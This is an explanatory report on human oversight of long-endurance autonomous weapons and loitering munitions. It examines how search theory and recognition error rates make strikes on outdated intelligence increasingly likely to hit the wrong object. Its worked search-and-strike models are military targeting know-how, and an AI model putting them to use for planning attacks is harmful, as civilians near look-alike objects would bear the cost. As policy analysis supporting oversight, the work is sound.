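# Human oversight of long-duration autonomous weapons under uncertain intelligence

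## What are long-duration autonomous weapons, and what is uncertain about their targets?

An autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Mines and ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles both meet this definition. "Long-duration" has no fixed threshold in hours, but these weapons keep searching or waiting for hours, and sometimes for months at sea. The information used to decide on a launch can therefore go out of date before the weapon strikes.

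Armed forces value this endurance (the time a platform can stay on its mission before fuel or battery runs out) because they often have to act on uncertain intelligence, meaning incomplete, doubtful or outdated knowledge of where a target is, what it is, or who is near it. The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s and 1990s. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), its developers had in mind enemy air-defence radars, which crews could move, so an air force might know the area a radar was in but not its exact position. The Harpy flies to the area, circles, and dives on a radar signal that matches its settings.

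### Two definitions and what they leave out

One influential definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025 that the ICRC has since revised, defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and apply force to one or more targets without human intervention. Once activated, the weapon is triggered by information from sensors, which may measure heat, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. It compares these readings with a target profile, the set of sensed features that causes it to treat an object as a target. This process does not require artificial intelligence. Most importantly, the user does not choose, and will probably not know, which object will trigger the strike, or precisely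 when and where it will happen.

The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) drew attention to the removal of "human", but this seems to change little because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person. The word "can" matters more. A weapon that an operator watches and may override still counts as autonomous, because it can select and engage targets without that person intervening.

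The two definitions differ on mines. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the Department of Defense excludes them from its directive. This exclusion is a problem for anyone studying long-duration weapons, because few weapons stay active longer than mines. Even in Washington the wording is unsettled, and Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means.

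The American glossary also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. So a weapon sent against "those tanks" is semi-autonomous, while one sent against "any tank of this type in the valley" is autonomous, even if the two carry identical seekers.

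This line is not entirely firm. The semi-autonomous category includes homing munitions that find their target only after launch, provided that crews follow procedures to maximise the chance that only the intended targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Crews depend on intelligence to meet that condition. If the tanks the crew meant to hit have driven off and other vehicles have taken their place, the munition may home in on something that nobody selected, yet still be classed as semi-autonomous.

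Three technologies are easy to confuse with autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone has an operator who actively controls it from elsewhere. With last-mile autonomy, software guides the final approach to a target that a person has already chosen. Decision-support software proposes targets or sifts intelligence about them, but applies no force. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish decision support, last-mile targeting and wholly autonomous weapons, and argue that an objection to one does not always apply to another. The ICRC similarly holds that autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a pre-defined target, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

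A weapon that loses its radio link during an attack is hard to classify. Wood and colleagues place this case under last-mile targeting. If the software only finishes the attack on the vehicle the operator marked, a person chose the target, but if it may pick another vehicle after the link is lost, the weapon has become autonomous in mid-flight. An observer on the ground probably could not tell these cases apart.

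### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate sorts weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding, deciding and striking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each strike. With a human on the loop, the strike goes ahead unless a person vetoes it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or veto a strike after launch.

Writers do not apply these labels consistently. Bode and Watts reproduce a five-level scale, based on Sharkey's work, that places a person who approves a target found by the machine on the loop. Elsewhere in the same study they call that arrangement "human-in-the-loop", as manufacturers do. American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, uses the terms differently again. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, it describes current systems as in the loop because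 a human initiates actions, and contrasts them with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Monitoring could mean that a person has a working veto or can do little more than watch a screen. It is simplest to ask whether a strike needs a person's approval, whoever or whatever found the target.

Even if labels such as "in the loop" were used consistently, they would not show how much the person knows about the target. An operator might have only a few seconds of poor infrared video in which to approve an object the software has marked, and would still be in the loop. A commander might launch an autonomous weapon at a radar on an empty ridge minutes after several independent sources have confirmed it. That commander would be out of the loop after launch, but could know much more about what the weapon will hit. Bode and Watts point out that advertisements show operators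 in calm, orderly surroundings, whereas soldiers with small portable munitions work close to the fighting, under stress, and may lack the awareness of their surroundings needed to assess a target the system suggests.

### How long the weapons stay, and what selects the target

Most of the flying weapons in this debate are loitering munitions, expendable armed drones that can wait over an area before crashing into a target. They fall between homing missiles, which have very little time or space to search, and reusable drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, which carry missiles and return to base. Smaller loitering munitions are also comparatively cheap. Bode and Watts say the Switchblade 300, an American model for infantry and special forces, probably costs around $50,000, compared with an estimated $32 million for certain Reaper variants.

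The times in the table come from their study and its companion catalogue, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), which has an entry for each system. Most of these times are advertised or reported figures, not test results.

| System | Endurance | What selects the target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel and anti-armour loitering munitions | 15 minutes to 6 hours | In most cases a person approves the strike, according to manufacturers | Bode and Watts |
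| Chien Hsiang (Taiwanese anti-radar munition) | 5 hours | Possibly the weapon itself | Watts and Bode |
| Harpy (Israeli anti-radar munition) | 9 hours | The weapon itself, within an area and radio frequencies that people set | Watts and Bode |
| RQ-4 Global Hawk (surveillance drone, for comparison) | Over 30 hours | None: it carries no weapon | Bode and Watts |

The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, flies for about two hours, and the Harop, from the same manufacturer, flies for several hours. Large armed drones can stay up for a day or more. Naval mines and the larger uncrewed submarines can remain at sea for weeks or months.

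A weapon's endurance does not determine whether it selects its own targets. A Reaper can outlast a Harpy, but a crew controls it remotely throughout. The Harop can attack radars like the Harpy, but it has a camera and a two-way data link. Its operator sets the holding area, can redirect the flight, picks the target from the video and can call off the attack. Whether the Mini Harpy meets the definition depends on its target. It can reportedly select and attack a transmitting radar without help, but it needs a person to guide it by camera against a silent target. Mines respond to their sensors alone. An uncrewed submarine is a carrier, so its classification depends on what it carries and on who or what releases that payload.

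### What the 2023 catalogue can and cannot establish

The catalogue covers 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states have acquired. Watts and Bode sorted them by main target into three anti-radar, eight anti-armour and thirteen anti-personnel systems. For each they recorded range, endurance, sensors, warhead, stage of development, and whatever they could learn about autonomous functions and human control. They used only public sources: manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' press releases, news reports, earlier catalogues and intelligence posted on social media.

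Bode and Watts found that manufacturers advertise most of these weapons as having a human in the loop. The operator authorises each strike, watches through a data link and can "wave off" an attack if, say, a civilian walks into view. Because a person authorises the use of force, Bode and Watts do not simply class such systems as autonomous weapons. But many of the designs appear to have a latent ability to find and strike targets unaided. They found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24 weapons, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Eighteen of the 24 were advertised as suitable for populated areas, where an operator's approval matters most.

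The finding is good evidence of what companies offered for sale in early 2023, but weak evidence of what soldiers did with the weapons. Watts and Bode acknowledge that they had neither used the systems nor watched tests of them, did not know the rules of engagement, and could not tell whether any force had fielded the latent functions. Companies might also exaggerate either human control or autonomy, since some buyers want reassurance about control and others want a weapon that still works under jamming. The sample counts types of weapon, not the number in use, so "most" means most of the designs listed. The finding does not measure the share of strikes that a person approved, and it does not cover the more than three years of development since.

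### Three kinds of doubt about a target

Long endurance was meant to deal with uncertainty about a target's location. The commander believes that the target exists and is somewhere in a general area, and the weapon searches that area for it. The typical target is a truck-mounted radar that moved overnight.

Even when a sensor has found an object in the right place, doubt remains about what the object is. A target profile can only approximate what the user means to hit, so some objects that are not lawful targets can also match it. Bode and Watts report that most recognition software could reliably detect only large and clearly specified objects, such as tanks, missiles and radar installations, and that background clutter, bad weather and enemy decoys could degrade its performance. Improvements in software since 2023 may have made that assessment out of date, although decoys improve as well.

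The remaining uncertainty is whether the object is still a lawful target and whether there are still few civilians near it. An enemy warship is a military objective by its nature, so it will still be one several hours later. A house is a military objective only while fighters use it for military purposes, and it may lose that status when they leave. A person's status can change even faster, because soldiers who surrender or are incapacitated by wounds are protected from attack. The ICRC therefore considers generalised profiles poorly suited to targets whose legal classification depends on circumstances.

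Good information about one of these matters may not help with the others. A radar signal on the expected frequency gives the Harpy the radar's location and a fair indication of its identity, but no indication of whether a bus has stopped beside it. The catalogue lists a radio-frequency seeker as the Harpy's only sensor, so people could take such a bus into account only before launch.

### The time since the last human decision

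All three doubts grow with time. It is better to measure that time from the last human decision than by the length of the flight. The last human decision is the latest moment before a strike at which a person judged whether force should be used. An example with invented times shows how much the two measures can differ.

At 11:00 a report places a mobile radar in a valley. At noon a commander launches a Harpy-type weapon, which circles until it detects a matching signal at 18:00 and then strikes. The flight and the time since the last human decision are both six hours. Suppose instead that the commander had launched a Harop-type weapon, and that an operator had studied its video and approved the attack at 17:59. The flight would be just as long, but the decision would be one minute old. Now suppose that staff had approved a fixed position as a target at 06:00, and that at noon a crew with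 orders but no new information had launched a small munition that reached it fifteen minutes later. This flight would be by far the shortest of the three, but the decision behind it would be more than six hours old.

For an autonomous weapon, the clock normally starts at activation. The ICRC holds that an attack begins then, since people can assess its lawfulness only before the weapon starts to select targets without them. Activation may come later than launch if someone switches on the search only when the weapon reaches its area. The starting point is harder to identify for a supervised weapon. A supervisor who lets a strike proceed has made a decision only if they considered it, but the record will show only that nobody used the veto, even if the supervisor was looking at another screen. A recent decision can also rest on old information. In the example, the report was already an hour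 old when the commander acted on it. An operator who renewed permission at 17:59 from the same report, without looking at the video, would have reset the clock without learning anything new about the valley.

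## How does endurance make up for missing intelligence?

A radar crew can transmit for a minute, switch off and drive away. A mobile missile launcher reveals its position when it fires, but it can then leave too. A ship that a patrol aircraft reported at dawn will be somewhere else by noon. In each case the attacker knows where the target was, but that information becomes less useful with every minute. One response is to send a weapon that does part of the searching itself. In principle, a weapon that can stay out longer can start from vaguer information. How well this works depends mostly on how fast the target can move. American naval scientists began to study this problem during the Second World War, when they were hunting submarines.

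### The Harpy and the anti-ship Tomahawk

In Vietnam the United States lost more than 200 aircraft to surface-to-air missiles, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. One response was the "Wild Weasel" mission, in which a lead aircraft exposed itself to a missile battery to show its companions where to aim, then tried to dodge the missiles. The first loitering munitions combined searching and attacking in a single aircraft, without risking a pilot. Israel Aerospace Industries first tested the Harpy in 1989.

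The Harpy's advantage over older anti-radar weapons was that it could search for longer. The HARM, an American anti-radar missile, has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation. Brookings reports that the Harpy can search for two and a half hours, while Watts and Bode's catalogue lists nine, perhaps because the figures refer to different versions.

Longer endurance raises a weapon's chance of detecting a radar that transmits only occasionally. In an invented example, a radar transmits in short bursts at random moments, once every two hours on average, and any weapon nearby can detect a burst. A weapon that can stay nearby for four and a half minutes has about a 4% chance of detecting one, while a weapon that can stay for two and a half hours has a 71% chance. The weapon can follow the signal to the radar, so it does not have to search the area. The crew can defeat the weapon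 by not transmitting, but then their radar cannot guide missiles, which may be all the attacker needs.

Once the radar stops transmitting, the weapon needs another way to find it, such as the Mini Harpy's camera. Endurance is of little use without a suitable sensor. The German company Dornier worked on a comparable anti-radar drone in the 1980s but could not develop a satisfactory seeker, and the project ended in 1994.

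The US Navy had a similar problem with ships. Naval Gazing's blog post *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020) traces the anti-ship Tomahawk to the growth of the Soviet fleet, which made the Navy want more anti-ship firepower on its surface ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the missile had a range of several hundred miles. It used inertial navigation, which calculates the missile's position from its own movements, and a radar seeker for the final attack. It entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983.

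The missile's long range made the information problem worse. A missile flying at 800 km/h (a round figure for illustration) takes half an hour to cover 400 km. In that time, a ship moving at 55 km/h (about 30 knots) could travel up to 27.5 km in any direction. Even if the report was perfect at launch, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 2,400 square km.

The Navy later withdrew the missile, but that does not prove that searching for ships had failed as an idea, because the Soviet Union, whose fleet had prompted the weapon, collapsed in 1991. The Navy has also returned to the idea. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, has described a Maritime Strike Tomahawk in development that adds a seeker for use against ships.

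### Searching for a target that stays put

The standard formula for such searches comes from the mathematician Bernard Koopman. Frost and Stone (2001), in *Review of Search Theory*, a study for the US Coast Guard, recount how he joined the US Navy's antisubmarine research group in 1943 and helped to turn its scattered results into a theory. His report of 1946 was secret at first, and he published the theoretical parts in 1956 and 1957. His random-search formula gives the probability P of finding a target that is somewhere in a known area:

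P = 1 − exp(−vWt/A)

Here v is the searcher's speed, W its sweep width, t the time it spends searching and A the area. "Exp" means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. Sweep width measures how well a sensor detects a given object in given conditions. Real sensors miss some nearby objects and detect some distant ones, so W is defined as the width of the strip in which a sensor that detected everything inside the strip and nothing outside it would find the same number of objects on average. A camera has a smaller W in fog, or when searching for a smaller vehicle.

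The search rate, vW, is the area the searcher sweeps each hour. In any short interval, the searcher sweeps a small fraction of A, and its chance of finding the target equals that fraction. The target escapes only if it goes undetected in every interval, and multiplying the chances of escaping detection in each interval together gives the exponential.

A drone flying at 100 km/h with a sweep width of 1.5 km can search 150 square km an hour. These numbers, like all the worked figures that follow, are illustrative and describe no particular weapon. In an area of 300 square km, the drone would find a fixed target 39% of the time within one hour, 63% within two and 95% within six. Each extra hour adds less to the chance of finding the target, falling from 39 percentage points in the first hour to about three in the sixth.

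After two hours the drone has swept 300 square km, equal to the whole search area, but it still misses the target more than a third of the time because it has flown over some places twice and others not at all. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, compares this with an ideal search in strips that never overlap, which would be certain to find the target by then. He also reports that the random-search formula roughly predicts how long people take to find a book on unordered shelves, scanning 100 to 200 books a minute. Frost and Stone regard the formula as typically a lower bound for a systematic search, so a well-planned flight should usually find the target somewhat more than 63% of the time.

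The formula also assumes that the target is in the area. Frost and Stone treat the probability of this, which they call the probability of containment, as a separate quantity. The chance of success depends on both this and the chance of detecting a target that is there. If staff think it 60% likely that a launcher is in the valley, a six-hour search has a 57% chance of success. Even an endless search cannot exceed 60%, so endurance cannot make up for missing intelligence about whether the launcher is there.

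However, an unsuccessful search is evidence that the launcher is not there. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, six hours without a detection cut the probability that the launcher is there from 60% to about 7%. A commander who saw that figure would have good reason to recall the weapon. A weapon that does not make this calculation will keep searching and may strike something else, a risk that the formula leaves out.

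### When the target can move

Koopman's formula has to change when A grows during the search. Suppose someone sees a vehicle, which then drives off in an unknown direction at a speed of up to u. The area of uncertainty, where the vehicle might now be, is a circle whose radius grows at u. *Solution of the Retiring Search Problem* (Morse, 1977) gives its area as πu²(T₀ + t)², where T₀ is the delay between the sighting and the start of the search, and t is again the time spent searching. When the time since the sighting doubles, the area quadruples.

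The searcher still covers vW each hour, but this is a shrinking share of the circle. Adding up those shares over the whole search gives a formula that Washburn (1980), in *Expanding Area Search Experiments*, takes from earlier work by Paul Coggins. With Morse's symbols it reads:

P = 1 − exp[−(vW/πu²) × (1/T₀ − 1/(T₀ + t))]

As t increases, the last fraction shrinks towards zero, so the part in square brackets approaches a limit. P therefore stays below a fixed maximum, however long the search continues. The table applies the formula to a drone that has the same search rate as before and arrives an hour after the sighting.

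| Time spent searching | Fixed target in 300 square km | Target moving at up to 5 km/h | Target moving at up to 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 39% | 62% | 2.6% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 72% | 3.5% |
| 6 hours | 95% | 81% | 4.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% | 5.2% |

The slow target is easier to find than the fixed one at first, because an hour after the sighting it can be anywhere in about 79 square km, compared with 300 for the fixed target. A drone that searches for six hours finds it about 80% of the time. The faster target can be anywhere in about 2,800 square km when the drone arrives, and in nearly 139,000 after six hours of searching. Searching for six hours instead of one raises the chance of finding it by less than two percentage points, and searching indefinitely would add less than one more.

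The ceiling depends on a ratio that Morse uses in his 1977 paper. The ratio is the area of the circle when the search begins divided by the area the searcher could have swept during the delay. It is about 0.5 for the slow target and about 19 for the fast one. In the example, the ceiling falls below 50% once the target can exceed about 8 km/h, a gentle jog. The formula squares the target's speed, so if the target can go twice as fast, the searcher needs four times the search rate to keep the same chance.

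Endurance is a good substitute for intelligence when the target is fixed or slow, or when it emits a signal that the weapon can wait for. It hardly helps against a fast, silent target. Whether a target counts as fast depends on the search rate. A searcher with ten times the rate would find the 30 km/h target about 37% of the time in six hours, but that gain would come from a better sensor or a faster aircraft, not from longer endurance.

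These results assume that the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the growing circle and that the search is random. Washburn calls the derivation plausible but questionable. It treats each moment of the search as independent of the last, although real searchers and targets follow continuous paths. He tested the formula with officers studying at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, who played a pursuit game in pairs on a screen. One player steered an evader that could not see its pursuer, and the other steered the pursuer, which was four or eight times as fast but had to wait ten seconds before moving.

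In three of the four versions of the game, the results did not differ significantly from the formula's predictions. In the fourth, the pursuers caught the evader clearly less often than predicted, which Washburn thought might reflect their lack of skill. This is modest support, as he admitted, since students playing a game with joysticks are very different from a drone searching a valley.

Better route planning helps, but not enough to make a search for a fast target effective. Morse devised a spiral search that starts where the target was last seen and concentrates effort near the centre. In one of his examples the ratio is 0.5, close to that of the slow target in the table, and the spiral succeeds about three-quarters of the time once the search has lasted as long as the delay. The random formula gives 62% for the slow target at that point, partly because Morse assumed that the target is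 more likely to be near the centre than near the edge. He still concluded that a late start seriously reduces the chance of success, and that searching for longer than the delay adds little.

The growing circle can overstate the area where the target might be. Few vehicles can drive at full speed in every direction, and a driver who does not know the vehicle has been seen may not leave at all. Morse notes that a shoreline can stop the area from spreading on one side. If the target can go no further, as on a small island, the area stops growing and Koopman's original formula applies again, so greater endurance again improves the chance of finding the target.

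The target's endurance may also be limited. Hohzaki and Washburn (2001), in *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem*, study a submarine fleeing after it torpedoes a ship, whose burning wreck marks its position. With their typical figures, the submarine's battery lasts about 2.3 hours at 15 knots. After that it must slow down, so the area where it might be grows more slowly than a circle that keeps expanding at 15 knots. They note that a mobile missile launcher poses the same problem on land after a detected launch, though a truck does not have the submarine's battery limit.

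### What newer reports and more searchers change

A fresh sighting resets the delay. If another drone sees the 30 km/h target when the weapon is only ten minutes away, a ten-minute search would succeed about 15% of the time, nearly three times the chance from an endless search based on the hour-old report. Four such reports, each followed by a ten-minute search, would raise the combined chance to about 47%, provided that all four concerned the same vehicle.

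The new report does not have to be very precise. Morse found that an error in the original position makes little difference if it is less than about half the radius of the circle when the search starts. For a 30 km/h target seen an hour ago, that allows an error of almost 15 km. A rough position that arrives quickly can therefore be more useful than an exact one that takes an hour to reach the weapon.

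Adding searchers raises the search rate. Against a fixed target, this only saves time. Four drones reach a 95% chance of finding it in an hour and a half, while one needs six hours. In one hour, one drone has a 39% chance and four have an 86% chance. Morse's 1974 paper explains that the chance doesn't quadruple because only the areas the searchers sweep can be added together, not their probabilities. Against a moving target, the timing matters much more. Four drones searching for six hours find the 30 km/h target about 17% of the time, while one drone searching for 24 hours finds it only 5% of the time. Both searches use 24 hours of flying, but the four drones do more of it while the circle is still small.

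Cooperation can also mean dividing the work. An article in the trade magazine European Security & Defence from early in the war in Ukraine describes reconnaissance drones that scan wide areas and inspect possible targets, while cheaper munitions with simpler sensors carry out the attack. It also reports that almost all developers were testing swarms, whose members share their positions and planned actions. Sharing this information could reduce overlap and bring the search closer to Morse's neat strips. According to the article, a person still decided whether to attack.

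Some missiles already receive new information in flight. TWZ's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile* describes an American missile with a data link that receives outside updates and lets several missiles coordinate their strikes. When the missile reaches the target area, an infrared seeker detects ships and classifies them by comparing them with a stored library.

An update passed only between machines does not renew the last human decision. Brookings points out that loitering munitions are most useful where an enemy blocks satellite navigation or communications. There, the weapon may receive neither new intelligence nor a new human decision, and has to rely on endurance alone.

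## Does a longer search mean more wrong strikes?

Koopman's formula gives the chance that a searcher finds its target, but does not cover anything else the searcher might find. A weapon on a long search also passes trucks, farm machinery and wrecks. Some will be look-alikes, objects that are not lawful targets but can match the target profile. Each extra hour gives the weapon another chance to find the target, but also another chance to strike something else. The relative size of these chances depends on how many look-alikes there are, how often the software mistakes them for targets, and whether the target is still there.

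### Adding look-alikes to the search

In the earlier example, a fixed target is somewhere in 300 square km and a drone sweeps 150 square km an hour. Suppose the software recognises the target on 90% of the drone's passes over it. There are also 0.5 look-alikes per square km, and the software mistakes 1% of those the drone passes over for targets. The weapon strikes at its first alert, the first time the software classes an object as a target. These inputs are invented, like those in the earlier examples.

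The drone sweeps half the area each hour. On average, it passes over the target 0.5 times and recognises it 0.45 times, and it passes over 75 look-alikes and mistakes 0.75 of them for the target. That makes 1.2 alerts an hour, of which 0.45 are correct, so a weapon that strikes at its first alert attacks the real target 37.5% of the time. Most alerts are false despite the 1% error rate because the area holds 150 look-alikes and only one target.

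If r is the hourly rate of true alerts and f the hourly rate of false ones, the chance of a wrong strike by time t is:

P(wrong) = f/(r + f) × (1 − exp[−(r + f)t])

The fraction is the share of alerts that are false. The part in round brackets is the chance that the weapon has struck anything by then, and it comes from the same reasoning as Koopman's exponential. With the numbers above, the chance of a wrong strike is 28% after half an hour, 44% after one hour and 62% after six hours.

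A longer search raises the chance of a wrong strike, but it raises the chance of a right one in the same proportion, from 17% after half an hour to 37% after six hours. A strike in the sixth hour is no more likely to be wrong than one in the first minute. The extra time does harm here only because it makes a strike more likely, and most strikes are wrong.

American military researchers derived equations of this form two decades ago for what they called wide area search munitions. *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* (Schulz, 2003) describes one that the US Army was considering, a loitering munition of about 100 pounds that would cruise for 45 minutes and recognise targets with a laser seeker. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) starts from the fact that such a weapon can attack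 only once, so it can hit the target only if it has not already destroyed itself on something else. In one of the paper's examples, the version of the weapon most likely to hit the target did so 53.5% of the time and struck a false target 31.8% of the time.

Their equation for a single pass with no overlap also provides a check on the assumption of random searching. With the numbers above, it gives a 47% chance of a right strike and a 51% chance of a wrong one after two hours, compared with 34% and 57% for a random search. Avoiding overlap helps somewhat, but the weapon still hits the wrong object about half the time.

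### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | True alerts per hour | False alerts per hour | Share of strikes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.45 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| Software always recognises the target | 0.50 | 0.75 | 40% |
| Software misreads 0.1% of look-alikes | 0.45 | 0.075 | 86% |
| Area of 1,200 square km | 0.11 | 0.75 | 13% |
| No target in the area | 0 | 0.75 | 0% |

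Cutting the misreading rate to a tenth of its value changes the result a great deal, but perfect recognition of the true target hardly changes it. If a manufacturer claims that its software recognises 90% or even 100% of tanks, a buyer therefore learns little about how often the weapon will strike the wrong thing. The buyer also needs to know how often the software mistakes other objects for tanks and how many such objects are in the search area.

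Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, multiplies these last two quantities and calls the product the false target attack rate. In the original example it is 0.005 per square km. He reports that earlier analyses had found the rate to be the "single most critical factor" in the success of such weapons. The rate varies with the target and the surroundings. Jacques expects it to be much lower for a Scud missile launcher in a desert than for a command van near a highway intersection.

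A mission planner would have to estimate that rate in advance. Kish and colleagues thought that all the inputs could come from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's forces. This seems optimistic for look-alikes, because even a good list of enemy units and equipment does not show how many delivery vans will be on the road that afternoon. A commander who is unsure where the target is may know even less about the civilian traffic around it.

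A larger search area contains more look-alikes but still only one target. In any given hour, the drone is less likely to pass the target, but it still passes 75 look-alikes. An old report on a moving target therefore makes the target harder to find and increases the share of strikes that are wrong. If the area of uncertainty has grown from 300 to 1,200 square km by the time the search starts, the share of strikes that hit the right target falls from 37.5% to 13%.

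If there is no target in the area, every strike is wrong. The weapon has a 53% chance of striking something within an hour and a 99% chance within six. Long endurance is most dangerous in this case, because a weapon with only half an hour of fuel would probably run out before striking anything.

Bode and Watts argue that as loitering munitions have come to cover wider areas and fly for longer, it has become less predictable where, when and against whom they use force. In the model, a wider area makes any given strike more likely to be wrong. A longer flight over a fixed area makes at least one wrong strike more likely, but it doesn't make any given strike less reliable as long as the target stays where it is.

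### When the target may have left

Targets often leave. Suppose the target is in the area when the search begins, is equally likely to leave at any moment, and leaves after two hours on average, while the look-alikes stay. In the next table, the third column gives the chance that the target is still in the area after the weapon has searched for the time shown in that row without an alert. The last column gives the share of strikes made at that moment that are right.

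| Time spent searching | Target still there, judging by time alone | Target still there, given no alert so far | Share of strikes at that moment that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 37.5% |
| 1 hour | 61% | 55% | 25% |
| 2 hours | 37% | 25% | 13% |
| 4 hours | 14% | 4% | 2% |

Departures explain only part of the decline. The rest comes from the search itself, because finding nothing is evidence that the target is not there, as with the launcher in the valley. The same reasoning applies to drones that only search. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) divides an area into cells and revises the odds for the most likely cell whenever the drone looks there and sees nothing. In that model, a false alarm wastes only the time a backup team spends checking the cell, but a weapon that strikes at its first alert has no such team.

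In this model, look-alikes trigger false alerts at the same rate whether or not the target is there, so a lack of false alerts gives no information about the target. After four hours, true alerts have almost stopped while false ones still arrive at 0.75 an hour, so nearly all late strikes are mistakes. Between the second hour and the sixth, the chance that the mission has ended in a right strike rises by less than one percentage point, while the chance of it having ended in a wrong strike rises by about twelve.

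Once the intelligence can go out of date, a longer search raises the total chance of a wrong strike and also makes each later strike less trustworthy. This is more worrying than the result for the fixed target. It happens even if the weapon's sensor and software work as well in the fourth hour as in the first.

The two-hour average is itself a guess about the enemy. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) points out that search planners calculate the chance of success from what they believe about the target's position, and the true chance may differ. Even the best plan given those beliefs can do worse in reality than another plan. If the target in the example actually leaves after one hour on average, the share of right strikes after an hour of searching is 16%, not the 25% that staff who assumed two hours would expect.

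### Errors that repeat

So far the model gives every pass over a look-alike an independent 1% chance of error, but real software would probably repeat its errors. If a certain water tanker looks enough like a missile launcher for the software to misidentify it at noon, the software will probably misidentify it again at one o'clock. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) gives an example from a different task, spotting drones in thermal video, where the software consistently mistook aircraft for drones.

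Jacques shows how such repetition arises even when software makes each decision separately. He imagines three kinds of object that the software misreads 5%, 10% and 20% of the time. They make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the look-alikes, so the average error rate is 10%. But an object that one munition misreads probably belongs to one of the more confusing kinds, so a second munition has a 14.5% chance of misreading it too. If the first munition reads the object correctly, the second one's chance of error is 9.5%.

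To see how much this matters for a single long flight, suppose in an extreme case that the software always misreads 1% of the look-alikes, never misreads the others, and none of them move. About 22% of areas would then contain no object that could fool the weapon, however long it flew. In the rest, a weapon that has found nothing for several hours has probably searched most of the ground, so fewer objects that could fool it are left to find. If the target leaves after two hours on average, the share of right strikes still falls, but more slowly, to 35% after one hour, 29% after two and 16% after four.

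So the steep fall to 2% depends on the software regularly getting new chances to make a mistake. Traffic creates these chances because new vehicles keep driving into the area. Changes in light or viewing angle do too, because they can make a familiar object look different. A parked convoy in an empty desert creates far fewer. Most real searches probably fall between the two versions, and in both, later strikes are less reliable than earlier ones.

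### How far to trust a measured error rate

Testers can measure a misreading rate only on particular images, and software often performs worse on images of another kind, a problem researchers call domain shift. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), co-written by scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that software gets worse at detecting vehicles from the air when the surroundings, road layout, vehicle types, lighting or camera angle change.

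Camouflage can greatly reduce how accurately software identifies vehicles. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained software on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage. They scored it by mean average precision, a measure out of 100 of how well software names and locates objects. It scored 86.6 on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles generally remained easy to see. The difficulty was telling similar types apart. The types included the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, so in some wars confusing them could lead to an attack on friendly troops. The test set had only 303 camouflaged images, collected from the web.

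*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested freely available software that had never been trained on military footage. The test material came from sites in France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees that partly hid people and vehicles. The best model scored 29.3% on a measure of average precision. No model reached 10% on a stricter version of the measure for small objects seen from the air.

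These scores are worse than a purpose-built military system should achieve, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data remains crucial. Part of the shortfall also came from the scoring, since some models found a tank but left its gun barrel outside the box they drew, which the test could count as an error. The test also put civilian and military vehicles in a single class, so it could not measure how often software mistakes a van for an armoured carrier, the error that matters most here.

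Infrared cameras keep working at night, but they have the same problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes how shifts in weather, time and place make it hard for infrared software trained on one set of drone footage to work on another. Changing the camera can also lower performance. In the tests on thermal video of drones, software moved from one camera system to another scored 0.459, against a baseline of 0.690. *SULAND v2* (2026) describes the same weakness in software that looks for landmines on the ground, which may do well on familiar scenes but fail with a new soil, different light or more clutter.

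Long missions make this harder to manage because conditions can change during a single flight. A weapon launched in clear afternoon light may still be searching at dusk, in rain. The error rate that testers measured in clear light may not hold in those conditions, and nobody makes a new decision when the weather changes.

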